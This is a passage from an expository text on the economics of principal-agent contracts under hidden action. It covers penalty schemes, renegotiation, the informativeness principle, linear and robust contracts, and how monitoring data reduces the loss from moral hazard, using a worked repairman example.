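The average penalty falls because very low output from a normal distribution is strong evidence of shirking. Stole measures the strength of this evidence by how fast the density at an outcome changes with effort, relative to the density itself. At z standard deviations below mean output, this ratio has size z, so it grows as output falls. He uses the ratio to prove that the average penalty is at most c′(a*)/z, which gives 1/4 for a cutoff at four standard deviations and 1/6 at six. The true figures are just under these limits.

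As the cutoff moves down, the average penalty approaches zero but never reaches it, and it falls very slowly compared with the growth of the penalty. To bring the average down to 0.1, the principal would need a cutoff about 9.9 standard deviations below normal output and a penalty of about 5 × 10²¹. *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2011) cites Mirrlees's scheme as a case in which no optimal contract exists, because a harsher contract can improve on any given one and none attains the limit.

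How far the result extends depends on the lower tail of the distribution. *The Mirrlees-Problem Revisited* (Müller, 1997) extends it to any distribution that meets two conditions, such as the gamma, beta and Weibull distributions. The first condition makes it enough to check small changes in effort, and the second makes low output a reliable sign of shirking. A double-exponential distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, fails the second condition. If it has a variance of 1 and effort only shifts it, F/f is about 0.71 at every cutoff below its centre, so the average penalty stays at that level however rare and harsh the principal makes the penalty. If the tail is heavier still and the density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, F/f eventually grows as the cutoff moves down, so harsher penalties make the scheme more expensive.

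Shifting support works so well because of the same ratio, F/f. With uniform noise, F is 0 and f is 1 at the lowest possible value, so F/f is 0 and the penalty is only 1.

### Are the penalties realistic?

Both shifting support and Mirrlees's scheme rely on penalties that the agent expects never, or almost never, to suffer. In practice, penalties have an upper limit, principals don't always impose them, and they sometimes fall on people who did nothing wrong. These problems are much more serious for Mirrlees's scheme than for shifting support.

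Mirrlees's scheme needs unlimited penalties to approach the first-best, whereas a penalty of one unit was enough when the noise was evenly spread. Kadan and colleagues exclude the Mirrlees case by putting a lower limit on the agent's utility, an assumption they call "exceedingly mild". The scheme can still be useful under such a limit. A principal who can't impose a penalty above 18.5 can put the cutoff at two standard deviations, at a cost of 0.42. Raising the limit to 165 million would save her only another 0.26.

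Reaching the first-best also depends on whether the principal would carry out the penalty. If the agent responds to Mirrlees's contract as intended, the principal knows that anyone she penalizes has complied and been unlucky. After the agent has acted, but before the output arrives, both sides would gain by cancelling the penalty in exchange for a slightly lower wage. But an agent who expects this has no reason to work. Stole therefore assumes that the principal can commit to keeping the contract unchanged, even when both sides would prefer to change it. Shifting support doesn't have this problem, because a compliant agent bears no risk and so gains nothing from a cancellation. The principal must still punish an agent she catches, however, and she may hesitate if this means dismissing someone she needs.

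Mistaken penalties are the most serious difficulty. Suppose that once in a million jobs a faulty sensor or a clerical error triggers the penalty, whatever the agent did. With a cutoff six standard deviations below normal output, these errors subject a compliant agent to an average penalty of 165 units, a thousand times the 0.16 in the table. With a cutoff at four standard deviations, they add less than 0.01. The cutoff that minimizes the average penalty is a little over four standard deviations, and that minimum is about 0.24. If the error rate is one in ten thousand, the best cutoff is about three standard deviations and the minimum rises to about 0.33. A principal who can't rule out such errors should therefore stop far short of the extreme penalties, and she will not get close to the first-best. With shifting support, even an error rate of one in a hundred raises the required penalty only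 from 1 to about 1.01, and a compliant agent's average penalty is about 0.01.

### Renegotiating after the work is done

Hermalin and Katz showed that removing the agent's risk does no harm if the principal has seen what the agent did.

An agent values pay of w at √w. High effort reduces its utility by 1 and gives a good outcome three times in four. Low effort doesn't reduce its utility and gives a good outcome one time in four. The agent could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. If a court could verify effort, the principal would pay a flat 4 for high effort, which leaves the agent with a utility of 2 − 1 = 1.

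If the contract depends only on the outcome, the principal has to pay 6.25 for a good outcome and 0.25 for a bad one. The agent values these at 2.5 and 0.5. High effort gives it ¾ × 2.5 + ¼ × 0.5 − 1 = 1 and low effort gives it ¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1, so it is just willing to work hard. The expected payment is ¾ × 6.25 + ¼ × 0.25 = 4.75, which is 0.75 more than the first-best wage.

Now suppose she watches the work and can offer a new contract before the outcome arrives. If she sees high effort, she offers a flat 4, which the agent values at 2, the same as its risky pay. If she sees low effort, the risky pay is worth only 1 to the agent, so she offers a flat 1. Either offer leaves the agent as well off as the risky pay would, so it is still willing to work hard. She pays 4, which removes the extra 0.75 without any severe penalty.

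If she doesn't see the effort, the same offer removes the incentive for high effort. She expects high effort and would like to save 0.75 by offering a flat 4, but an agent who foresees this can choose low effort and get 2 instead of 1. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) show in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* that she then can't get high effort with certainty. In equilibrium the agent randomises between effort levels. Because she is unsure which level it chose, she doesn't offer everyone a generous flat wage, which would overpay an agent who had shirked. The best contract is a menu of pay schemes, some of them safe.

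The principal also has to observe effort accurately. Suppose she mistakes low effort for high one time in ten and offers a flat 4 when she does. Low effort is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 to the agent, more than the 1 it gets from high effort, so the original contract no longer induces high effort. The new offer also has to come before the outcome, because afterwards there is no risk left to remove. If the principal, rather than the agent, makes that offer, the first-best action still has to be implementable by a contract on the outcome.

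### An agent with no objection to the work

The remaining way to reach the first-best requires no evidence about the action. In an extreme case from Holmström's 1979 paper, effort causes the agent no disutility up to some level, and effort beyond that level is impossible. The first-best is to work at that level, and the agent will do so under the contract that shares risk best. More generally, Holmström expects the loss from hidden action to be smaller when the disutility of effort rises more abruptly.

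Principal and agent can still disagree about risk. According to Holmström's lecture, Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross asked when the two would rank all gambles the same way while sharing the risk optimally. He answers that their attitudes to risk must make it optimal for each to take a fixed share plus or minus a fixed sum. For example, suppose both value money at its natural logarithm and the agent gets a share α of the proceeds x. The agent's utility is ln(αx) = ln α + ln x and the principal's is ln(1 − α) + ln x. These differ only by a constant, so the principal and the agent prefer the same investment.

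Suppose the agent, a fund manager, can choose between a safe 4 and an even chance of 1 or 9. With log utility, both sides prefer the safe 4, because ln 4 is about 1.39 and the gamble's expected utility is only ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. A risk-neutral manager with the same share would take the gamble, because its average of 5 is higher.

Even a small disutility of effort can make the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. The safe investment gives a manager with logarithmic utility about 0.29 more units of utility than the gamble. If finding it reduces his utility by 0.3, he takes the gamble. The principal can tell from a payoff of 9 that he didn't choose the safe investment, but not that he was avoiding the search. She also has to know that the agent shares her preferences, which is a fact about the agent's type.

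The table sets out what each route needs.

| Route | Requirement | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing contract | A court can verify the action, or both sides can measure all the luck in the outcome; the principal can hold a disobedient agent to its outside option | The agent has guaranteed pay, or the outcome omits something the principal cares about |
| Shifting support | Every tempting alternative produces, often enough, outcomes that are impossible under the right action | Small shirking is too hard to detect, or a tempting alternative gives the same possible outcomes |
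| Sale of the project | The agent is risk-neutral and can cover its losses | The agent is too poor or dislikes risk |
| Mirrlees's extreme penalties | Very low output is overwhelming evidence of shirking; penalties have no limit and the principal will carry them out | Penalties have a limit, errors occur, or the lower tail is too heavy; the principal only approaches the first-best in any case |
| Renegotiation | The principal sees the action accurately before the outcome arrives; if she makes the new offer, the action is implementable | She sees nothing, or mistakes shirking for work |
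| No conflict over the action | The agent bears no private cost of the right action and ranks risks as the principal does | The right action costs the agent more than it gains, or the principal is wrong about its aims |

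## What is lost when outcomes are only a noisy sign of the action?

When no route to the first-best is available, the principal has to base pay on outcomes that depend partly on luck, which can raise her costs in two ways. If the agent dislikes risk, she must compensate it for pay that varies with luck. If the agent's pay can't fall below a set minimum, she can reward good outcomes but can't charge for bad ones, and the agent may end up with an agency rent, which is pay beyond what is needed to make it take part. Either cost can lead her to settle for less effort than in the first-best.

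### The cost of risk

Holmström derives how a principal should vary pay with the outcome. Let f(x, a) be the probability density of outcome x when the agent supplies effort a, and let fₐ be the rate at which it changes as effort rises. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral and puts a weight of λ on the agent's utility. The incentive constraint requires that a little more effort raise the agent's utility from pay by exactly as much as it raises the disutility of effort. A multiplier μ measures how much the principal would gain from loosening that constraint slightly.

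Now raise the pay s for one outcome x by a small amount. Per unit of pay, this costs the principal f, since she pays it only when x occurs. It raises the agent's utility by u′(s)f, which she values at λu′(s)f. It also changes the agent's incentive to work by u′(s)fₐ, which she values at μu′(s)fₐ. In the best contract the cost equals the sum of the two gains, and dividing by u′(s)f gives

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

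The last fraction, the likelihood-ratio term, is positive for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If μ were zero, the right side would be the same for every outcome, and the agent would be fully insured by a fixed wage. Holmström proves that μ is positive if effort burdens the agent and improves the outcome. Pay therefore has to depart from full insurance, and it departs further when the outcome is stronger evidence about effort.

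Suppose, in car insurance, that careful driving makes accidents rarer but no less severe. The likelihood-ratio term is then the same for a scratched door as for a wrecked car, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible for both.

In the repairman example from the same paper, the machine's running time x follows an exponential distribution whose mean is his effort a. He values pay s at 2√s, effort costs him a², and λ is 1/2. The likelihood-ratio term is (x − a)/a² and 1/u′(s) is √s, so

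√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a².

If he supplies some other effort b, his expected utility is 2λ + 2μ(b − a)/a² − b², which is highest at b = μ/a². He will therefore choose a only if μ = a³, which makes the formula √s = λ + a(x − a).

The average of √s is λ, and its variance is a⁴ because x has a variance of a². Average pay is therefore λ² + a⁴. The owner's expected profit plus λ times his utility comes to

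a + λ² − λa² − a⁴.

If she could see his effort, she could pay a flat wage and achieve this value without the last term, so a⁴ is the cost of making him bear risk. With λ = 1/2, the expression is highest at a = 1/2, compared with a = 1 without the last term.

| | Owner sees effort | Effort is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4 | (x/2 + 1/4)², or 5/16 on average |
| Owner's expected profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
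| Repairman's utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Weighted welfare | 3/4 | 9/16 |

Weighted welfare falls by 3/16, of which 1/8 comes from the lower effort and 1/16 from the risk. The owner could get more effort, but the loss from risk rises with the fourth power of effort. Raising effort from 0.5 to 0.7 would add 0.08 to weighted welfare before counting risk, but would increase the loss from risk by about 0.18.

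The table overstates her own loss, because with a fixed weight the repairman is also better off when his effort is hidden. If she had to give him a utility of 3/4 in both cases, seeing his effort would raise her profit from about 0.19 to 0.32.

### When is the formula valid?

The derivation uses the first-order approach, which considers only small changes in effort. This is valid in the repairman's case because his utility has a single peak as effort varies. In general, a contract might make slightly less effort unattractive but still leave the agent better off making no effort. Holmström left the question open in 1979, and Mirrlees had already shown that the approach can fail.

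*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) finds that the first-order approach usually works if the agent has a good enough outside option. An example in the paper's first version has a manager with logarithmic utility whose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000. His pay can't be negative. If his outside option is worth $0, the best contract aims for an average output of $177,200 and pays him nothing for output below $113,100. Under this contract he does equally well by making almost no effort, and the first-order approach gives the wrong contract because it ignores this alternative. Once his outside option is worth more than about $600, the approach gives the right contract. The owner then has to offer him more, which raises his payoff from the intended effort faster than his payoff from making almost no effort.

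Their theorem requires the agent to be at least moderately risk-averse, and a large enough range of low outcomes whose probability falls more and more slowly as effort rises. They also tested the approach in 25 numerical cases. Except in the cases with Student-t output, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, it held at every outside wage above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly higher than the wage an employer would pay if the agent had no alternative. With heavy tails, a disastrous outcome is weak evidence about effort, so it carries little penalty under the contract and giving up becomes attractive.

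Earlier conditions for the approach were much stricter. Azevedo and Wolff explain that researchers had looked for conditions that work whatever the agent's outside option, and these exclude even normal output with logarithmic utility. Their own theorem requires a good enough outside option but doesn't give the threshold in advance, and it takes the effort the principal wants as given. Where the approach fails, it understates the cost of hidden action because it leaves out some of the actions the contract has to deter.

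### What is an extra signal worth?

Suppose the principal can observe a second signal y as well as the outcome x. Holmström proves that a contract using both can make both parties better off exactly when y adds information about the action. This is the informativeness principle. In symbols, y is worthless if the joint probability splits into two factors,

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) h(x, a),

so that effort affects only the factor without y. Anyone who knows x then learns nothing more about effort from y.

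Paying by such a signal only adds a lottery to the agent's pay. The principal can replace the lottery with a fixed sum that the agent values equally. The agent's incentives stay the same, and the principal pays less on average because the agent dislikes risk.

Even a very noisy signal is worth using if the bonus tied to it is small enough. Suppose the principal adds a small bonus of ε when the signal y is favourable, and deducts enough when it is unfavourable to leave average pay unchanged. The agent's incentive to work improves in proportion to ε, but the loss from the extra risk grows only with ε², so for a small enough ε the gain outweighs the loss. Holmström concludes that even "the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

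A signal can be valuable even if the agent has no influence over what it measures. Suppose the repairman's machine also contains a part that he can't service, which lasts 1/2 on average, as his own part does when his effort is 1/2. The machine stops when either part fails, after 1/4 on average. To get an effort of 1/2 from him, the owner has to pay as follows if it stops at exactly that time:

| What the owner knows | Pay after a breakdown at 1/4 | Average pay over all jobs |
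|---|---|---|
| Only the running time | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| His part failed | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| The other part failed | 9/16 | 3/8 |

Knowing which part failed saves her 1/8 per job, half the cost of the risk he would otherwise bear. Holmström's example of an uncontrollable event is a natural disaster that destroys a crop. The harvest then provides no information about how hard the farm workers worked, so their pay shouldn't depend on it, except for ordinary risk-sharing.

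The principle doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, and collecting it may cost more than it saves. Holmström warns that an informative signal may have no value if the principal can use only simple contracts, such as those that pay a fixed share. The proof assumes that the agent dislikes risk and that the agent's pay can move both up and down.

### Rent under limited liability

In the running example, the agent doesn't mind risk but payments can't be negative. Let t₁ and t₇ be what the owner pays for rewards of 1 and 7. She pays nothing for a reward of 0, which only staying at home can produce. The repairman prefers the thorough service to the quick one if

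(5/6 − 1/2) t₇ + (1/6 − 1/2) t₁ ≥ 1, or t₇ ≥ 3 + t₁.

Her expected payment for the thorough service is then at least 2.5 + t₁. The lowest t₁ she can set is 0, so the cheapest contract pays 3 for a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. She keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and he gets a rent of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

He gets this rent because he could do the quick service and hope for a reward of 7. That would bring him 1.5 on average at a cost of 1, so she has to leave him at least as much for the thorough service. The size of the rent depends on how well the signal separates the two actions. Suppose she pays only for a signal that is ℓ times as likely after a thorough service as after a quick one, and that never occurs if he stays at home. If the quick service costs c₂ and the thorough one c₃, his rent is

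(c₃ − c₂)/(ℓ − 1) − c₂,

or zero if this is negative. The first term is his expected pay from a quick service when the bonus is just large enough to make him thorough. With costs of 1 and 2, a ratio of 5/3 leaves him 0.5 and a ratio of 1.5 leaves him 1. A ratio of 2 leaves him nothing, which is why the gauge described earlier gave the owner the full first-best value.

A high rent can also change the action she wants. She can get the quick service for 1 and keep 3 by paying him 1 unless the reward is 0. If the thorough service cost him 2.5 instead of 2, its surplus would still be higher, at 3.5, but the bonus would have to rise to 4.5, leaving her only 2.25. She would then choose the quick service, and 0.5 of surplus would be lost instead of going to the repairman.

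In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) calculate how much surplus can be lost. They assume that better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort, and that more effort never reduces the surplus. In the worst case, the ratio of the first-best surplus to the actual surplus equals the number of effort levels.

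With two effort levels the proof is short. Let success be worth v to the principal, with probability p if the agent shirks and q if the agent works. Effort costs the agent c, and shirking costs nothing. To get effort, the principal must make an expected payment of qc/(q − p), so she forgoes it if c is more than v(q − p)²/q. The surplus from effort is then less than v(2p − p²/q), which is less than twice the pv she gets without it. For example, if v is 100, effort raises the chance of success from 10% to 100% and c is 82, effort would create a surplus of 18. Paying for effort would leave the principal only about 9, so she pays nothing and gets an expected 10 from an agent who shirks.

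A floor on pay also limits the informativeness principle. Suppose that after a reward of 1 the owner inspects the machine, and finds a skipped step half the time if the service was quick and never if it was thorough. A skipped step proves that the service was quick, but she already pays nothing for a reward of 1 and can't pay less. A clean report doesn't help either, because together with a reward of 1 it is still more likely after a quick service than after a thorough one. She would do much better to inspect after a reward of 7. A reward of 7 with a clean report is 10/3 times as likely after a thorough service as after a quick one, so paying 2.4 for that combination leaves the repairman no rent.

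### Why optimal contracts are fragile

The best contract in the running example leaves the repairman indifferent between the two services. If the true chance of a reward of 7 after a thorough service is 82% instead of 83.3%, he expects 0.46 from it and 0.5 from a quick one. He switches to the quick one, and the owner's profit falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Paying slightly more than 3 would protect her against small errors like this, but the best contract for a more complicated job can be much stranger.

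*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with four actions and six possible rewards.

| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under the best contract | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The contract pays the agent 3.93 when the reward is 5 and nothing when it is 5.2, so an agent that can hide or destroy a little output will do so. Paying nothing for 5.2 deters the most costly action, the only one that can produce that reward. All four actions leave the agent equally well off under this contract. The principal makes about 2.95 if the agent picks the action she wants and about 1.98 if it picks the free one.

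Holmström's repairman contract has a similar weakness. Once the machine has run for longer than 1.5 units of time, as it does in about one job in twenty, the repairman's pay rises faster than the machine's earnings, so the owner would gain by breaking the machine.

### The cost of paying a fixed share

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward, so the agent gets αRᵢ − cᵢ from action i. In the running example, a share of 1/4 is enough to get the quick service and leaves the owner ¾ × 4 = 3. A share of 1/2 gets the thorough service and also leaves her ½ × 6 = 3. No other share does better, so this simpler contract leaves her with half a unit less than the best contract would.

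In other cases the loss can be much larger. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one when the agent has n actions. Dütting and colleagues describe the family of cases behind this bound. With three actions, it includes the following:

| Action | Expected reward | Cost | Surplus | Share needed | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
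| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 99% | 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 2.98 | 99.99% | 1 |

Every linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, earns the principal at most 1. If each action always produced its expected reward, she could pay 9,997.02 for a reward of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, and keep 2.98. Linear contracts do badly because the share doesn't depend on how clearly the outcome identifies the action. The gap can be this large only when the agent has many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst-case ratio between the best contract's profit and the best linear contract's grows only with the logarithm of H, and the same holds for costs.

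The bound of n also holds relative to the first-best surplus, so with n actions the best linear contract earns the principal at least 1/n of that surplus. With three actions, that is at least a third. In the running example, the contract earns three-quarters.

### Protection against unknown actions

A linear contract becomes more attractive when the principal doesn't know everything the agent can do. Suppose the repairman knows a trick that costs him nothing and yields a reward of 7 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Under the bonus of 3, the trick brings him 0.6, more than the 0.5 from a thorough service. He uses it, and the owner's profit drops from 3.5 to 0.8. If she instead gives him half of any reward, the trick is worth 0.7 to him and the thorough service 1, so he sticks with the service.

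The share protects her against any other trick too. Let U be the utility the agent can get from the actions she knows about. It will choose an unknown action only if that brings it at least U. Since no action has a negative cost, its expected pay must then be at least U, and the expected reward at least U/α. She keeps the rest, which is at least

U(1 − α)/α.

The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for the result, which is that an unknown action that benefits the agent must also benefit the principal.

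*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. The theorem assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that payments can't be negative and that the principal knows of at least one action with a positive surplus. In the running example, the best guarantee comes from paying the agent a share of √(2/6), or about 58%.

| Contract | Profit if she knows every action | Guaranteed profit if there may be others |
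|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 3 for a reward of 7 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 25% | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 58% | 2.54 | 1.07 |

Moving from the bonus to the 58% share lowers the owner's payoff by almost a full unit if the repairman has no tricks, and raises her worst-case payoff by only 0.4. A linear contract doesn't always protect her, since a 25% share guarantees her nothing.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who knows all the actions, their costs and their expected rewards, but not how the rewards vary around those averages. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also studies uncertainty about how effort leads to outcomes, not about which actions exist.

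Carroll's result covers only contracts that don't involve chance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that the principal can improve her guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, find that the improvement can be arbitrarily large, even if she knows only one action besides doing nothing. Randomising helps only if the agent's hidden options don't depend on which contract she draws. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) questions the assumption that the principal never learns about new actions by watching the agent over time.

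The guarantee also depends on the principal knowing what the agent wants. The argument for it rules out a negative cost for staying at home, but the rival's secret promise of 2 units, described earlier, gives the repairman exactly that. A thorough service under the 58% share brings him only about 1.46, so he stays at home and the owner gets nothing.

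## How much does more monitoring data help?

A scanner can check the same part many times, and a whole class can review one teacher. By the informativeness principle, each of these signals helps a principal who faces a risk-averse agent if it adds information about the action. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) works out how quickly the loss from hidden action shrinks as signals accumulate.

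In the model, a risk-averse agent chooses one action from a finite list. The action produces n signals, drawn independently from the same distribution, and pay can depend on all of them. Every signal is possible under every action, so no set of signals can rule out any action. Pay has a floor, which can be very low but prevents the unlimited penalties of Mirrlees's scheme. The principal wants a particular action, the target. Her loss is the average pay she needs to induce the target, minus what she would pay if she could see the action.

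### An exponential rate

The size of the loss depends on how different the signals look under different actions. Frick and colleagues measure this by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If signal j has probability pⱼ under one action and qⱼ under another, then

KL(p, q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the signals come from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

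They prove that the loss under the best contract is

exp(−Kn + o(n)),

where K is the smallest value of KL(deviation, target) among the actions that cost the agent less than the target, and o(n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with n. The loss therefore shrinks exponentially, and the rate depends only on the cheaper action that is hardest to detect. The agent's degree of risk aversion affects the size of the loss but not this rate.

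The order of the two distributions matters. In the running example, a reward of 7 has probability 1/2 after a quick service and 5/6 after a thorough one. If the owner wants the thorough service, the rate is

KL(quick, thorough) = ½ ln(3) + ½ ln(3/5) ≈ 0.29

per signal. The reverse divergence is about 0.24. It gives the fastest rate at which a test can stop passing quick services while still passing most thorough ones, which turns out not to be the owner's main problem.

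A contract with only two wage levels achieves the rate of 0.29. The principal sets a pass mark and pays a high wage above it and a low wage below it. More complicated contracts may do better for a given n, but Frick and colleagues show that once n is large enough, this advantage is smaller than the benefit of even 1% more signals. With a linear wage, which rises steadily with the average signal, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

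### Why the pass mark should be lenient

Suppose the owner has n identical machines, and the repairman decides once whether to give them all a quick service or a thorough one. The owner would know if he stayed at home. Servicing all the machines quickly reduces his utility by 1, and servicing them all thoroughly reduces it by 2. He values pay of w at √w and could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. If the owner could see his work, she would pay him 9 to service the machines thoroughly, and he values that pay at 3.

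When she can't see it, his utility from pay must still average 3. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so she pays 9 plus the variance of that utility, and the variance is her loss. Let p be the probability that he passes after a thorough round and q the probability that he passes after a quick one. Passing must be worth 1/(p − q) more to him than failing, to make up for the extra unit of effort. The variance is then

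p(1 − p) / (p − q)².

In this formula, a higher chance q that a careless repairman passes requires a wider gap between the two wages, but the added cost is modest as long as q stays well below p. A higher chance 1 − p that a careful repairman fails exposes him to more risk, and the loss is roughly proportional to 1 − p. With a lot of data, the owner should therefore lower the pass mark to make 1 − p as small as possible.

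She can't lower it much below half the machines, because nearly every quick round would then pass too. The chance that a thorough round produces exactly half 7s is (5/6 × 1/6)^(n/2) times the number of ways to arrange the 7s, roughly 4^(n/2). The product is roughly (5/9)^(n/2), or e^(−0.29n), which is the rate in the theorem.

The table gives the loss under three contracts. The lenient contract uses the lowest pass mark that works without negative pay. The halfway contract sets the pass mark midway between the average results of the two services, rounded up. Under the steady contract, each reward of 7 adds the same amount to his utility, and the loss is 1.25/n.

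| Machines | Lenient pass mark | Chance that a thorough round fails it | Loss, lenient | Loss, halfway | Loss, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 28 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 410 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 9,500 | 0.0006 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 in 4.4 million | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

With ten machines, the lenient contract pays about 9.04 for a pass and 0.11 for a fail. A quick round passes 62% of the time, so the test is a poor way to find out what the repairman did. The contract still makes him willing to be thorough, because a quick round raises his chance of the low wage from almost zero to 38%.

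No other contract can make the loss shrink faster. If pay varies among the results that a thorough round usually produces, the repairman's pay depends on ordinary luck, and the loss shrinks only like 1/n. To do better, the owner has to keep pay flat around those results, and the wider the flat region, the faster the loss shrinks. But if the flat region extended below the average result of a quick round, the repairman would almost always get the same pay whether his round was thorough or quick.

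Frick and colleagues work out a second example with normally distributed signals. The signals have a mean of 1 if the agent works and 0 if it shirks, with a variance of 1, and the first-best pay is about 16.1. Their formulas give a loss of 12.95/n for the best linear wage, where n is the number of signals. With ten signals, the loss is 1.3, compared with at most 0.58 for a lenient two-level wage. With twenty, it is 0.65, compared with at most 0.004, and a linear wage would need about 3,600 signals to get its loss that low. But with very few signals, the linear wage does better.

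Leniency fits some evidence on bonuses. In a survey by Joseph and Kalwani (1998), the most common answer among firms that used bonus contracts was that between 75% and 100% of workers received the bonus. Firms could have other reasons for paying so many workers a bonus, such as keeping staff.

The same reasoning affects which monitoring system a principal should buy. Frick and colleagues compare two systems that each give either a good or a bad signal. The first gives a bad signal for 80% of shirkers and 1% of workers, and the second for 99% of shirkers and 20% of workers. The first has a rate of 3.2 and the second 1.5, so with plenty of data, one signal from the first is worth about two from the second. Someone who only wanted to learn whether the agent had worked would value the two systems equally in the long run.

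### When the agent has guaranteed pay

A lenient pass mark works because the wage for failing can be low enough to cancel what the repairman would gain by shirking. But suppose the law guarantees him pay of 4, which he values at 2. Even if he always fails the test, a quick round then leaves him with at least 1, as much as he could get elsewhere. If careless work sometimes passes, he therefore earns an agency rent, which a stricter pass mark reduces.

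With ten machines, the guarantee raises the best pass mark from 5 to 8 and the loss from 0.017 to about 0.80. With forty machines and the guarantee, the best pass mark is 29 and the loss is about 0.05, compared with about a millionth without the guarantee.

Frick and colleagues show that the loss still shrinks exponentially in such cases and that a two-level wage still achieves the best rate. But with only two actions, the rate falls to the Chernoff distance, which is the KL divergence to each of the two signal distributions from the distribution midway between them. It is about 0.07 for the two services and 1/8 in the normal example, where the original rate was 1/2. In both cases the principal eventually needs about four times as much data for the same improvement. With more than two actions, the change affects only the agent's cheapest action, so the rate is unaffected when that action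 is easy enough to detect.

### Deviations that more data barely reveals

The theorem requires every deviation to change the distribution of the signals. If a shortcut leaves the rewards unchanged, like the bypassed safety switch, the divergence is zero and no number of machines will reveal it. Shortcuts that change the distribution only slightly are almost as troublesome. Suppose he can skip a minor step, which lowers the chance of a reward of 7 from 83% to 80%. With forty machines and a pass mark of 20, skipping it raises his chance of failing by only about 1 in 200,000, so he would skip it to save even a ten-thousandth of a unit of utility. Once the owner has to deter this shortcut as well, the rate drops from 0.29 to 0.004.

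If the agent can reduce its effort by arbitrarily small amounts, the exponential rate disappears. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for annotators who compare pairs of a language model's answers to produce training data for it. The annotator chooses the fraction η of comparisons to make carefully and labels the rest at random. The company checks n items by asking the same annotator to label them again. The two labels for an item agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is close to 1 if the annotator's opinions are stable.

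Here the linear wage does better than the two-level wage, reversing the earlier ranking. With n checks, the loss shrinks like 1/n under a linear wage, which is the fastest rate any contract can achieve, and like 1/√(n log n) under a two-level wage. To make the loss ten times smaller, the company needs ten times as many checks with a linear wage and, because of the logarithm, somewhat fewer than a hundred times as many with a two-level wage.

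A lenient pass mark fails here because an annotator who is slightly less careful is still almost certain to pass. The mark has to be within about √(log n / n) of the expected result, so that a little extra care noticeably changes the chance of passing. A mark this close also makes careful annotators fail more often. A linear wage, by contrast, rewards small improvements at every level.

How much the company can save by using better checks instead of more checks depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal responds to small changes in the action. One of these checks has Fisher information c²/(1 − c²η²), so at η = 0.5, a check with c = 0.98 provides nearly as much information as five with c = 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend repeated labelling over comparison with an expert for questions of taste, because an honest annotator may agree with himself much more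 often than with the expert.

Which result applies depends on the job. If the agent's only real temptation is to skip a whole procedure, the finite model fits and the pass mark should be lenient. But if the agent can cut its effort slightly throughout the job, a lenient test barely constrains it.

The signals also have to be separate enough for their luck to average out. The theorem extends to signals that are correlated over time if they meet this condition. But suppose that one time in a hundred, a bad batch of parts makes a thorough round look exactly like a quick one on every machine. The owner's loss then never falls below about 0.01, even with a million machines.

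### An agent that can change course

The repairman in these examples decides how to work before any results come in. If he chose separately for each machine and could see the earlier results, he would have no reason to be thorough after reaching the pass mark.

Frick and colleagues let the agent choose its action a fixed number of times, T, with n/T signals after each choice. The best rate is then the original one divided by T. A two-level wage still achieves it, but the agent must pass a separate lenient test for each period. Whether the agent sees earlier signals makes almost no difference to the loss when each period has many signals. The result doesn't cover an agent that can change its action after every signal, because a single lapse then leaves too little evidence.

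Long relationships raise the same difficulty. Roy Radner developed one approach in a 1985 paper, which is to review average performance over many periods instead of reacting to each result. Over 100 jobs, a thorough repairman can expect about 83 rewards of 7, with a standard deviation of 3.7, while one who is always quick can expect 50. A review therefore makes it easy to tell the two apart.

The review is much worse at deterring a single careless job. With a pass mark of 70, a thorough repairman fails only about one review in 3,400, but hurrying one job changes the verdict only about once in 9,300 reviews. If the most he can lose is worth 100 times the effort he saves on that job, hurrying must change the verdict at least once in 100 reviews to deter him. The owner would have to raise the pass mark to 78, and a thorough repairman would then fail about 6% of the time.

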